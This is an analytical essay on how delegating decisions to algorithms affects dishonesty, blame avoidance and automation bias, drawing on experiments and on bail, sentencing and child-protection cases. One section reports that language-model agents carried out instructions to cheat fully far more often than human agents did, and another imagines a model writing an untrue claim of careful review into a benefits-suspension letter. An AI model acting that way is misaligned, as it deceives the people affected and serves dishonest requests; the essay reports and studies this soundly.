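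In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose between agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. A benefits manager who picks the tool with the largest "savings" in a trial may be making this kind of choice, although she could also believe the savings come from catching more fraud.

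Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied who gets blamed for an unfair choice when the decision can be delegated. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points. A decider could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. In some versions she could pass the choice to the second player, who stood to gain as much as she did from the unfair split. In some versions a receiver could also give up 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others as punishment.

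When the second player chose the unfair split, receivers mainly punished that player and largely spared the decider who had delegated. Deciders delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't. About 40% of second players chose the unfair split, so a decider who delegated could expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 for choosing the fair split. When the same people played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and receivers didn't punish deciders more.

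This is clear evidence of blame avoidance but not of fading, since a decider could clearly see what would probably happen to the receivers and delegate for that very reason. In the die-roll experiments, no other player could punish a cheat, so avoiding punishment explains little of the rise in cheating there, although people may have cared what the researchers thought of them.

Bartling and Fischbacher also let some deciders delegate to a die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers shifted some blame away from these deciders, but less than when deciders had delegated to a person. Delegating therefore gave deciders some protection even though a die, like a machine, can't be guilty.

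People can shift blame to an intermediary who has no real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people who chose selfishly through a powerless intermediary were punished less than people who did so directly. Players punished the intermediary more when the intermediary had to choose between two unfair outcomes than when the original decider chose one of those outcomes. A benefits officer who can choose only between suspending a payment and cutting it could take blame that belongs to the people who designed the choice.

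Using a spokesperson doesn't always shift blame, however. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told recipients about an unfair division of money. Recipients punished both of them more when the spokesperson broke the news, because of how the spokespeople communicated it.

### Whether people ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people

Sliders and training data have no obvious human equivalent, so the first two studies by Köbis and colleagues can't show whether delegating to a machine makes dishonesty more tempting than delegating to a person. In the third study, the researchers tested this by asking 390 people to write instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent in the die-roll game. The writers then stated which reports they had wanted for each roll. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn up to 50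 cents for reporting what the writers had wanted. The main machine agent was GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI.

About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. This is similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the slider. The researchers found no reliable difference between what people asked of machines and what they asked of other people. So people seem to ask for less cheating in a chat window than with a slider, perhaps because they have to put what they want into words.

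Independent readers classified 40% of the instructions as dishonest, mainly because they saw requests for partial cheating where the writers had reported none. The readers may have been too suspicious, or some writers may have hinted at a little cheating in words that let them deny it.

The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions did. Human and machine agents almost always obeyed honest instructions. But when told to cheat fully, for example with "please cheat for the maximum", 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% of the machine agents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The difference remained when the researchers gave each group the instructions meant for the other.

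About 14% of the instructions asked for full cheating. If 100 people wrote instructions at that rate, human agents would cheat fully for about 6 of them and machine agents for about 13, so full cheating would roughly double even though people were no more willing to ask for it.

The fourth study repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they paid a 35% "tax" to the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues analysed the instructions written by 695 people, after excluding 257 others whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. The remaining group was therefore probably more attentive than the general public.

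This time people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. They wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents 85.0%. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and independent readers couldn't detect it in the instructions. As before, the larger gap was in compliance. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and machine agents 61%.

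The researchers also tried adding warnings to the instructions for the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll game, a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair had little effect on the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instruction, worked best, but someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and current systems may refuse more or less often. The finding about the people who wrote the instructions doesn't depend on the model in the same way.

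Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the institute's statement that "using AI creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiments measured what people asked for and what the agents did. The researchers also asked about guilt, responsibility and other moral feelings, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

### From a few cents to a benefits office

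Participants in the die-roll experiments knew the truth and could gain by misreporting it. A benefits officer who confirms a suspension usually doesn't know whether the family has done anything wrong, and confirming it saves her only a little time. The die-roll results are therefore better evidence about how people excuse a wrong they could easily recognise than about how they fail to notice one. They apply most directly to professionals who are tempted to be dishonest, such as a manager whose bonus depends on the amount her office recovers.

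Because the sums were small, the results could overstate or understate how much people would cheat at work. Someone might cheat a research institute out of 25 cents because it seems trivial but never falsify a client's file. But a manager with a large bonus at stake has more reason to look for an excuse. In the formula above, raising the gain from 25 cents to a month's salary would lead many more people to cheat, unless their discomfort rose too.

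Cheating in the die-roll game also takes money only from the research budget. In the tax game, cheating took money from a charity that participants said they supported, and about 22% of instructions still asked for it, close to the 25% in the die-roll game. The games differ in too many other ways to show that a victim makes no difference. Neither game includes an identifiable victim, such as a named family with rent to pay, which might stop many people who would underpay the Red Cross by a few cents.

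Professionals also have duties, supervisors and records. A caseworker can lose her job for falsifying a file, whereas a participant in an online experiment risks almost nothing. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, but how much this deters anyone depends on what the evidence shows. A written rule to suspend families who forget a payslip would be embarrassing in court, but a record of a manager asking for "maximum recovery" would look like ordinary management. A vague instruction could therefore protect the manager from other people's blame as well as from self-blame.

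The officer is more like the human agents, who had to decide whether to carry out someone else's instruction. More than half of them refused fully dishonest requests, although refusing could cost them money. An officer has more to lose by refusing than a 50-cent bonus, but she also has professional duties and can see the file. If the office let the tool suspend payments automatically, it would remove a person who might have refused. The same could happen less visibly if she stayed in her job but confirmed everything.

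Language models can also put the officer in the position of giving instructions. Suppose she has glanced at one page of a file and asks a model to "write a letter explaining the suspension". The model writes that the department has carefully considered the family's circumstances. She would probably hesitate to type that sentence herself, because she knows it isn't true. Sending it is probably easier, because the model added the claim without being asked and she only has to press send.

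## Telling lost moral awareness from trust in the machine and avoidance of blame

Suppose a benefits officer confirms a system's recommendation to suspend a family's payments, which will leave the family unable to pay its rent. Her office's guidance is to telephone first in such cases, but she doesn't. She may have made this mistake because she lost awareness of the family, because she trusted the system's assessment of the claim, or because she knew nobody would blame her for following the recommendation.

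### Changing the situation

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the officer's situation and seeing whether she still confirms.

| Change | Lost awareness | Trust | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the system is often wrong | Confirms less often, by the same amount whatever the family could lose | Confirms less often, especially when the family could lose a lot | Keeps confirming if the recommendation still protects her |
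| She will have to answer by name for a wrongful suspension | Little change | Little change | Confirms less often |
| The screen describes the family | Confirms less often | Little change | Little change |

An officer who no longer thinks about the family still responds to news about errors, because she thinks her task is to judge accuracy. Researchers also have to vary the harm to distinguish her from an officer who trusts the system. If a suspension would make one family lose a week's spending money and another lose its home, the trusting officer should want stronger evidence before she risks the home.

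If officers want to avoid blame, naming them should make them confirm less often when they must answer for wrongful suspensions and more often when they must answer for overrides. An office that records names only for overrides therefore gives such officers more reason to confirm. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give a medical example. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system for monitoring prescriptions, risk being flagged as "overprescribers", which can damage their reputations or even make them lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this kind of deference as separate from automation bias, because a doctor can give in to the pressure without trusting the system.

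Being named may also make an officer more careful, as accountability did for people in the flight simulation that Cummings cites. An officer who trusts the system might then read the file more closely and change her mind. Researchers could reduce this problem by waiting until she has finished reading and the file has closed before telling her that she will be named.

The description of the family must not contain new evidence about the claim, because that would give an officer who trusts the system a reason to revise her estimate. Researchers need only move a few facts from the second page to the top of the screen. A vivid description could still arouse sympathy in an officer who had noticed the family all along, so researchers also need to know what officers notice without it.

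### What the measures capture

The most direct approach is to ask officers what they considered without mentioning ethics, because a question such as "Did you consider the family's welfare?" would draw their attention to the issue. Raters who don't know which screen each officer saw can then count the answers that mention harm, fairness or the family. If an officer brings up the rent unprompted, she probably noticed it. If she doesn't mention it, that is weaker evidence that she missed it, because she may have thought it too obvious to write down, and an officer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to leave it out.

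Questionnaires are easier to use but less specific. The business ethicist Scott Reynolds developed a moral attentiveness scale, which measures how often people say they encounter ethical dilemmas and think about them. Moral disengagement scales measure how far people accept certain excuses, such as that nobody should be blamed for following a superior's instructions. Both usually measure fairly stable tendencies, so researchers can use them to see whether some kinds of people respond more strongly to a system output. They can't use them to see what an officer noticed in a particular file, because someone who is usually attentive may still miss the family on a busy afternoon.

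Questions about using the tool have similar problems. Westover (2025), in *It's Not My Responsibility*, measures "ethical awareness" partly by asking professionals whether they know of potential biases in their system, which is knowledge about the tool. The professionals also report whether they consider the ethical implications of their decisions when using it, but someone who regularly misses those implications could sincerely say yes.

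Westover claims to have found moral disengagement in finance, health care and criminal justice, but the figures in this unreviewed preprint are inconsistent. Three psychological mechanisms supposedly account for 51%, 38% and 32% of the same total, which adds up to 121%. Westover also reports experimental results for how information was presented, but the experiment's described design doesn't include that factor. The preprint's findings shouldn't count as evidence unless someone can check the data.

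Ratings of responsibility are hard to interpret because "responsible" can mean having caused something, having a duty or deserving blame. A low rating could reflect either lost moral awareness or avoidance of blame, since a professional who feels fully responsible may deny it to protect herself. Intentional binding avoids such denials but is too narrow a measure to replace the ratings.

Override rates measure how often officers reject recommendations, but they are hard to interpret unless researchers know which recommendations were wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officers override 40. The override rate is 4% whether they caught 40 of the mistakes or overturned 40 correct recommendations. Even if every override was justified, researchers couldn't tell from the rate why officers let the other ten mistakes through.

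Few studies seem to have measured moral awareness directly in professionals who use these tools. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked participants, mostly students, about responsibility and guilt, while Green and Chen inferred laypeople's priorities from their decisions. Domin and Klawitter recruited managers but asked them what they would do rather than what they noticed.

### An experiment with 400 caseworkers

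In a hypothetical experiment that combines the measures, 400 caseworkers read the same file, with a risk score of 0.83 and a recommendation to suspend payment. The file contains a plausible innocent explanation for the irregularity and a statement that the family will miss its rent without the money. Half the caseworkers must "confirm or override the recommended action", and the other half must "choose whether to suspend or continue payment". Neither instruction mentions the family, so any difference between the groups comes from wording the decision as an output to confirm or as a choice to make.

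After the file has closed, researchers tell half the caseworkers in each group of 200 that they will have to answer by name for a wrongful suspension and can't use the recommendation as an excuse. All the caseworkers then decide, write down what they considered, and estimate the chance that the claim is irregular. An estimate of 80% or more counts as accepting the score.

In this example, 80 caseworkers suspend the payment when they see the choice wording, and 120 suspend it when they see the confirm wording. The other results depend on which explanation is right.

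| Result | Choice wording | Confirm wording, lost awareness | Confirm wording, trust | Confirm wording, cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended payment, out of 200 | 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Mentioned the family unprompted, out of 200 | 140 | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| Accepted the score, out of 200 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Suspended payment, out of 100 not named | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Suspended payment, out of 100 named | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

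The gap between the wordings is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 30 points. The wording clearly matters, but the gap alone doesn't show why.

To test for lost awareness, researchers would compare caseworkers who mentioned the family with those who didn't. Suppose that under either wording, 25% of those who mentioned the family suspended the payment, compared with 75% of those who didn't. With the choice wording, 35 of the 140 who mentioned the family and 45 of the 60 others would suspend it, or 80 in total. With the confirm wording, the figures would be 15 of 60 and 105 of 140, or 120 in total. The share who mentioned the family was 40 points lower with the confirm wording, and the suspension rate was 50 points higher among those who didn't mention it. Multiplying 0.40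 by 0.50 gives 0.20, which accounts for the whole 20-point gap in suspension rates between the two wordings.

The calculation for trust is similar. If 75% of caseworkers who accepted the score suspended the payment, compared with 25% of the others, raising the number who accepted it from 60 to 140 would also account for all 20 points. Mentions of the family would stay the same.

If caseworkers wanted to avoid blame, the confirm wording would not change what they noticed or believed. The gap would be 40 points among those who weren't named and zero among those who were. The experiment would easily detect this 40-point difference, which has a standard error of about 9 points.

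Real results would probably be mixed. If mentions of the family fell only from 140 to 100, lost awareness would account for 10 of the 20 points (0.20 × 0.50), and something else would have to explain the other 10. A modest wish to avoid blame would also be hard to detect. If naming caseworkers reduced the gap by 20 points instead of 40, the result would be barely distinguishable from chance.

The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that noticing the family affects the decision. But a caseworker who has already decided to suspend may leave the family out of her explanation, or raise her estimate of the risk to justify the decision. A second experiment could randomly assign some caseworkers to see the family's situation at the top of the screen. If this closed the gap between the wordings, lost awareness would be a much more convincing explanation.

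### Deferring on a moral question

People may also defer to a machine when they know they face a moral question. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The others first heard answers that went against accepted moral norms in 12 of the 18 dilemmas.

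In one group, these answers came from six people posing as participants on a video call. In the other groups, they came from a supposed AI system that either gave only its answers or added a sentence or two of reasoning. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. Participants then answered aloud and on an individual form.

By the researchers' measure, participants conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the human group, and less to the AI that gave none. But 56% of spoken answers in the human group differed from those on the forms, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. People seem to have agreed with the human group partly to avoid standing out, and they had less reason to please a machine. "What is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me," said one participant who had heard the AI without reasons.

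Venerina and colleagues conclude that people who heard the AI's reasons really changed their moral judgments. They may have, but the forms came straight after the spoken answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether any change lasted. It also found no clear difference between the human group and the group that heard the AI's reasons, but with only about 40 people in each group, that doesn't mean the human and the AI had equal influence.

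The measure of conformity is a bigger problem. The researchers took the reference answers from the control group, whose views the AI was supposed to contradict, yet they counted answers closer to the reference as more conformist. This makes sense only if they first reversed the control group's answers, which they don't say they did. The experiment also didn't test professionals, and nobody's welfare was at stake. But if its main result holds up, benefits officers who confirm most of a system's outputs haven't necessarily missed the ethical question.

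The philosophical analysis by Jovchevski and colleagues helps explain what would still be wrong. They distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the officer confirms the recommendation without looking at accessible evidence against it, which they regard as negligence. In the strong form, she has seen the evidence but still gives the system's output more weight. They argue that this can compromise her autonomy, for example when she acts against her own considered judgment, and that it interferes with her duty to exercise that judgment when the stakes are high.

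Their argument about duty depends on what kind of reason she can give. "The system is usually reliable" is a reason to believe the score, but it doesn't address whether this family should lose its income when there is evidence that the score is wrong. An organisation keeps a person in such decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons in each case. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that a harmful error caused by this kind of deference is morally worse than the same error made by a fully automated system.

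One objection is that an officer who lacks confidence in her own judgment may be sensible to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is clearly better than people, but they think trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. They cite a study by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour cells with AI assistance. The experts abandoned their own assessments for the AI's in 67 cases, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Deferring brought no overall gain in those cases, but chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

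A trust game by Klingbeil and others supports this view more clearly. Among participants who thought another player was very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% chose to cooperate when they received no advice. When advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation, 44% did, while advice labelled as an expert's had no reliable effect. These participants followed the AI against their own reading of the evidence.

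Researchers can't tell from the distinction between weak and strong bias whether someone noticed the ethical question, since an officer can read every page but treat the rent as irrelevant. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors people make because an unreasonable workload keeps them from checking. If the officer has one minute for each file, her office may be mainly at fault. Researchers would have to give caseworkers enough time before drawing conclusions about their attention or trust.

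### Whether a machine takes the blame

An officer who follows a machine to avoid blame is counting on other people to treat her more leniently for it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people are more lenient in such cases. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine if another participant received a payment. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes at the same rate as the participants.

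The researchers picked one of the ten answers at random, and the recipient got the payment only if that answer was correct. Recipients decided in advance how they would respond to success or failure, with or without delegation. They could raise or lower the decider's earnings by up to 40 units (€4).

| Average adjustment to the decider's earnings | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, human agent available | 7.29 | 8.26 |
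| Failure, algorithm available | 8.53 | 12.96 |
| Success, human agent available | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Success, algorithm available | 23.78 | 27.00 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 4.43 units more than people who had used their own answers, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person had no statistically significant effect. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines makes it easier to avoid punishment than delegating to people.

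The researchers didn't test whether delegating had a larger advantage with the algorithm than with a person. The advantage was 4.43 units with the algorithm and 0.97 with a person, a difference of 3.46 units, or about 35 cents. A rough calculation from the published results gives a standard error of 2.7 units for this difference, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who delegated to the algorithm also got 3.22 units more after a success. That increase wasn't statistically reliable, but it suggests that recipients may have liked the decision to use the algorithm. Because the averages were positive even after failures, the supposed lighter punishment was, on average, a larger reward.

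Deciders didn't seem to be using delegation to avoid blame. About 56% delegated when the agent was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could be due to chance. People who thought they had made more mistakes on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which is consistent with wanting the recipient to get the money. A caseworker may behave differently if she has learned over several years that her managers question her only when she overrides the system.

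### When the organisation gains

An organisation can gain from unclear responsibility even if its employees get no protection. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe how people and organisations use a technology or process to obscure their moral responsibility and so avoid having to explain bad outcomes. They call this "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering, in which criminals hide illegal cash by mixing it with legitimate income.

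Their simplest example involves no technology. A university department chair wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face its supporters' anger. She has the authority to abolish it herself, but appoints a committee she knows will do it for her. When the supporters complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

The example meets the five conditions in the definition. The chair is responsible for the curriculum, and she gives the committee a part in causing the change. By appointing it, she implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly. This obscures her own part in the decision, so she fails to account for it properly. The supporters can't challenge her real reasons because they think she only set up a process. Dropping the subject may still have been right, since the definition doesn't require a bad decision.

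Suppose instead that the chair appoints a committee because she believes in democratic government, although she knows that any committee would abolish the subject. Rubel and colleagues don't consider this laundering, because she only has to explain why she appointed the committee. The outcome and her knowledge of it are the same in both versions, so investigators would need evidence of her reasons to tell the two apart.

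Their main example from technology is Facebook's advertising system. In 2017, ProPublica reporters found that it let them target advertisements at users in a category called "Jew hater" and suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, and a senior executive said the company had never intended this use. Rubel and colleagues think this explanation drew attention away from Facebook's decision to sell targeted advertising with very little human oversight, which saved it labour costs. They accept that the company may only have been negligent, but think it still laundered whatever responsibility it had.

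This makes the concept broad, but it doesn't cover every use of an algorithm to influence people. Uber reminded drivers of their earnings goals to keep them working, and Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering because the company openly explained the purpose. They do object to its messages predicting "surge" prices, which encouraged drivers to work but didn't guarantee higher fares. Uber's former chief executive said the market set the price, but the company had designed the system that raised fares in response to demand, and it used the prospect of higher fares to attract drivers.

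A benefits office could launder its agency in a similar way. Suppose a manager lowers the cut-off for suspension from 0.90 to 0.80 to meet a savings target, then tells families that an objective system flagged their claims. Families could challenge her decision if she published the new cut-off and her reason for it. If she keeps both secret, the officer's click also protects her, because she can tell families who complain that a trained officer reviewed their case, even though the officer never knew the cut-off had changed.

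## Evidence from courts, welfare offices and child protection

Judges, child protection workers and benefits officials are regularly given a score, a recommendation or a rigid rule when they make decisions. Researchers and official inquiries have examined several of these settings closely, but they mostly recorded what people decided or how they explained their decisions. Their findings are therefore better evidence about trust and blame avoidance than about loss of moral awareness.

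### A bail recommendation that added no prediction

In Kentucky, a court employee interviews people soon after their arrest and phones a judge, who sets bail within minutes, deciding whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. During the call, the judge could hear about the alleged offence, the defendant's history and a risk level, which the employee worked out from a checklist. On the checklist, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the level but not the points.

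In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, so judges received a recommendation but no new prediction. They could override the recommendation by giving the employee a reason as short as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright estimates that the change raised this share by 15 percentage points, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison. Judges still demanded money from more than half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it.

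The 15 points may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". The recommendation seems to have added the other 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the line were released without money bail, this is a relative increase of about 40%. Allowing for judges who had ignored the risk level before the law gives an estimate of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30–40%.

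Another comparison makes trust in the prediction an even less likely explanation. Judges hardly needed a tool to see that defendants with only a misdemeanour charge and none of the checklist's risk factors were low-risk. Before the law, 66% of these defendants avoided money bail, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards.

Albright explains the effect by what a mistake costs the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she keeps someone in jail who would have done nothing wrong, nobody can. In Albright's model, she demands money when

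P(detained) × D < P(misconduct) × M,

where D is the cost to her of detaining someone and M is the cost to her of releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested again. Suppose that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, that releasing him carries a 20% risk of misconduct, and that D is 2 and M is 6. Demanding money costs the judge 1.0 and releasing him costs 1.2, so she demands money. If a recommendation lets her share the blame and lowers M to 4, releasing him costs only 0.8. She lets him go without having changed her mind about the risk.

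Blame avoidance is a plausible explanation, but Albright inferred it from the pattern of decisions and did not measure what judges feared. Because the recommendation came from the legislature, some judges may have followed it out of a duty to respect the law. Others may have taken it as a sign of what a normal decision looked like. The law also changed the judges' task. Instead of choosing a bail condition, they now had to accept a recommendation or give a reason for rejecting it, much like the caseworkers who see the "confirm or override" wording in the hypothetical experiment. We can't tell from the data whether this made judges give less thought to defendants, or from the model, which assumes that judges care only about their reputations.

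Elections provide a more direct test of blame avoidance, because they change how closely the public watches a judge but not how accurate the tool is. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Trust in the tool could explain this only if that trust rose and fell with the electoral calendar. But judges might become harsher before an election even without a tool, so the recommendation may have mattered less than the wish to look tough.

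### What judges say about the scores

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of them. The judges decided whether to detain defendants or release them, with or without conditions. They had a risk score, an arrest report and short statements from lawyers and pretrial officers. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes.

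Some judges were frank about using the score as cover. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, said that when a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he would sometimes cite the score to justify not doing so. Judges in one county spoke of a "rule", named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might appear in it the next day. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges usually opened by saying that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When a score didn't suit them, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

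Someone who cites a score when it supports her decision and dismisses it when it doesn't probably knows that she is making a choice. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later saw her interrupt a lawyer who was citing a low score and order his client's detention because the charge involved a high-capacity ammunition magazine. Whether or not she was right about either defendant, she was clearly considering more than the score.

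Judge Brown's account is closer to automation bias. He said he normally wanted to know why a score was high, but when he was rushed and unprepared, he might turn straight to the number and take it as one less thing to worry about. A judge who does this could miss something morally important elsewhere in the file.

Another judge, Judge Davis, seems to have set aside an ethical issue for reasons unrelated to the risk-scoring tool. She said that her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go. She found this frustrating but told herself that her role was to "call balls and strikes", like a baseball umpire. She had noticed what the defendants needed and decided that dealing with it was not her job.

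The interviews can't reveal much about lost awareness, because a judge can't describe something about a defendant that she never noticed. Judges who agree to talk to a researcher about risk scores may also have thought more about the scores than their colleagues have.

### Judges who go their own way

Judges often depart from risk scores, which suggests that the scores do not reliably make them stop exercising moral judgment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, which introduced risk scores in the early 2000s. One tool recommended keeping low-risk people convicted of nonviolent offences out of jail and prison, but judges did so in fewer than half of these cases.

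The scores still affected sentencing. Defendants who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges locked up others instead, so the tool had no overall effect on incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac also found no solid evidence that it reduced reoffending.

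Much of the disagreement between judges and the tool concerned young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they see young people as less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. Judges prevented almost three-quarters of the estimated increase, apparently because they still treated youth as a reason for mercy. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures from the tool as systematic and suggestive of other objectives.

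Green and Chen found something different when laypeople saw risk scores. The judges had a professional tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency, and years of practice in applying it. That may have kept them from giving risk too much weight, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

Departing from a tool isn't always a sign of moral attention. In the courts where the scores had most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same high score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. That comparison measures how well judges predicted misconduct, so it can't distinguish a judge who misjudged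 the risk from one who knowingly accepted more risk to avoid jailing a teenager.

A second Virginia tool, used for sex offenders, shortened their sentences overall, even though the sentencing guidelines allowed it only to increase the recommended range for those at higher risk. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. They suggest that a low score may have politically protected from blame judges who already favoured a shorter sentence, since they could point to the score if the person reoffended. As in Kentucky, the tool may have made judges more lenient by protecting them from blame, so blame avoidance doesn't always harm the person whose case is being decided.

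Some judges barely use the tools. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports, based on interviews, that judges routinely ignored a sentencing tool and that some didn't know they were supposed to use it. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on the Kentucky and Virginia reforms found tremendous variation in how closely judges followed recommendations. A score can't distance a judge from a defendant if the judge never looks at it, so any distancing effect must differ greatly between judges in the same state.

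### Child protection workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls from teachers, relatives and others who suspect child abuse or neglect. They decide whether to "screen in" each report, which sends an investigator to the family. An investigation can frighten a family and draw it into the welfare system needlessly, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

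Since August 2016, the workers have also seen a score from 1 to 20 produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version used county records to predict whether a child would enter foster care or be reported again within two years. Workers saw the highest score for any child in the family on either prediction. If the foster care score was 18 or above, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could approve an exception.

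For some time, a technical fault made database searches return zeros for some items, so the tool could treat a family with a history of reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers followed incorrect scores. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

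| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Would have deserved the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Deserved the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Displayed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

The tool clearly affected decisions. After its introduction, workers screened in more of the highest-risk reports, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. But workers and their supervisors rejected about a third of the recommendations marked mandatory, and rejected them more often when the label was wrong.

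They were especially good at spotting danger the tool had missed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to screen in a report that qualified for the mandatory label regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

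These results are evidence against extreme automation bias. Workers could still listen to the caller and open the county's records, which contained the correct information, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may not have realised that a particular score was wrong. They would have made much the same decisions if they had given the scores little weight and relied on the call and the records. But they can't have ignored the scores entirely, because decisions changed when the tool was introduced.

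Workers were less successful at compensating for scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they screened in families with inflated scores about as often as those with correct scores. They may have paid closer attention to danger to a child than to the harm of a needless investigation. But the main fault replaced real records with zeros, which would usually lower a score, so errors that raised scores may simply have been smaller and harder to spot.

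### Keeping the family in view

Interviews and observations help explain these decisions. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours with nine of the county's call screeners and four of its supervisors. The researchers sat beside most of them as they worked and asked them to think aloud.

Workers used what they knew about a family's circumstances to decide how far to rely on the score. They also recognised that the tool's predictions didn't match their own aims. The tool predicted foster care within two years, but workers had to decide whether the current allegation needed an investigation. This evidence suggests that they were still considering that question rather than treating the score as the answer.

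But Kawakami and colleagues also found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much workers relied on the tool. A supervisor had to complete an override process to close a report with a score of 18 or more, but not to accept the recommendation. She might therefore screen in a family to save effort or avoid blame, even if she doubted that it needed an investigation. The rise from 58% to 71% could reflect this pressure as well as trust in the score.

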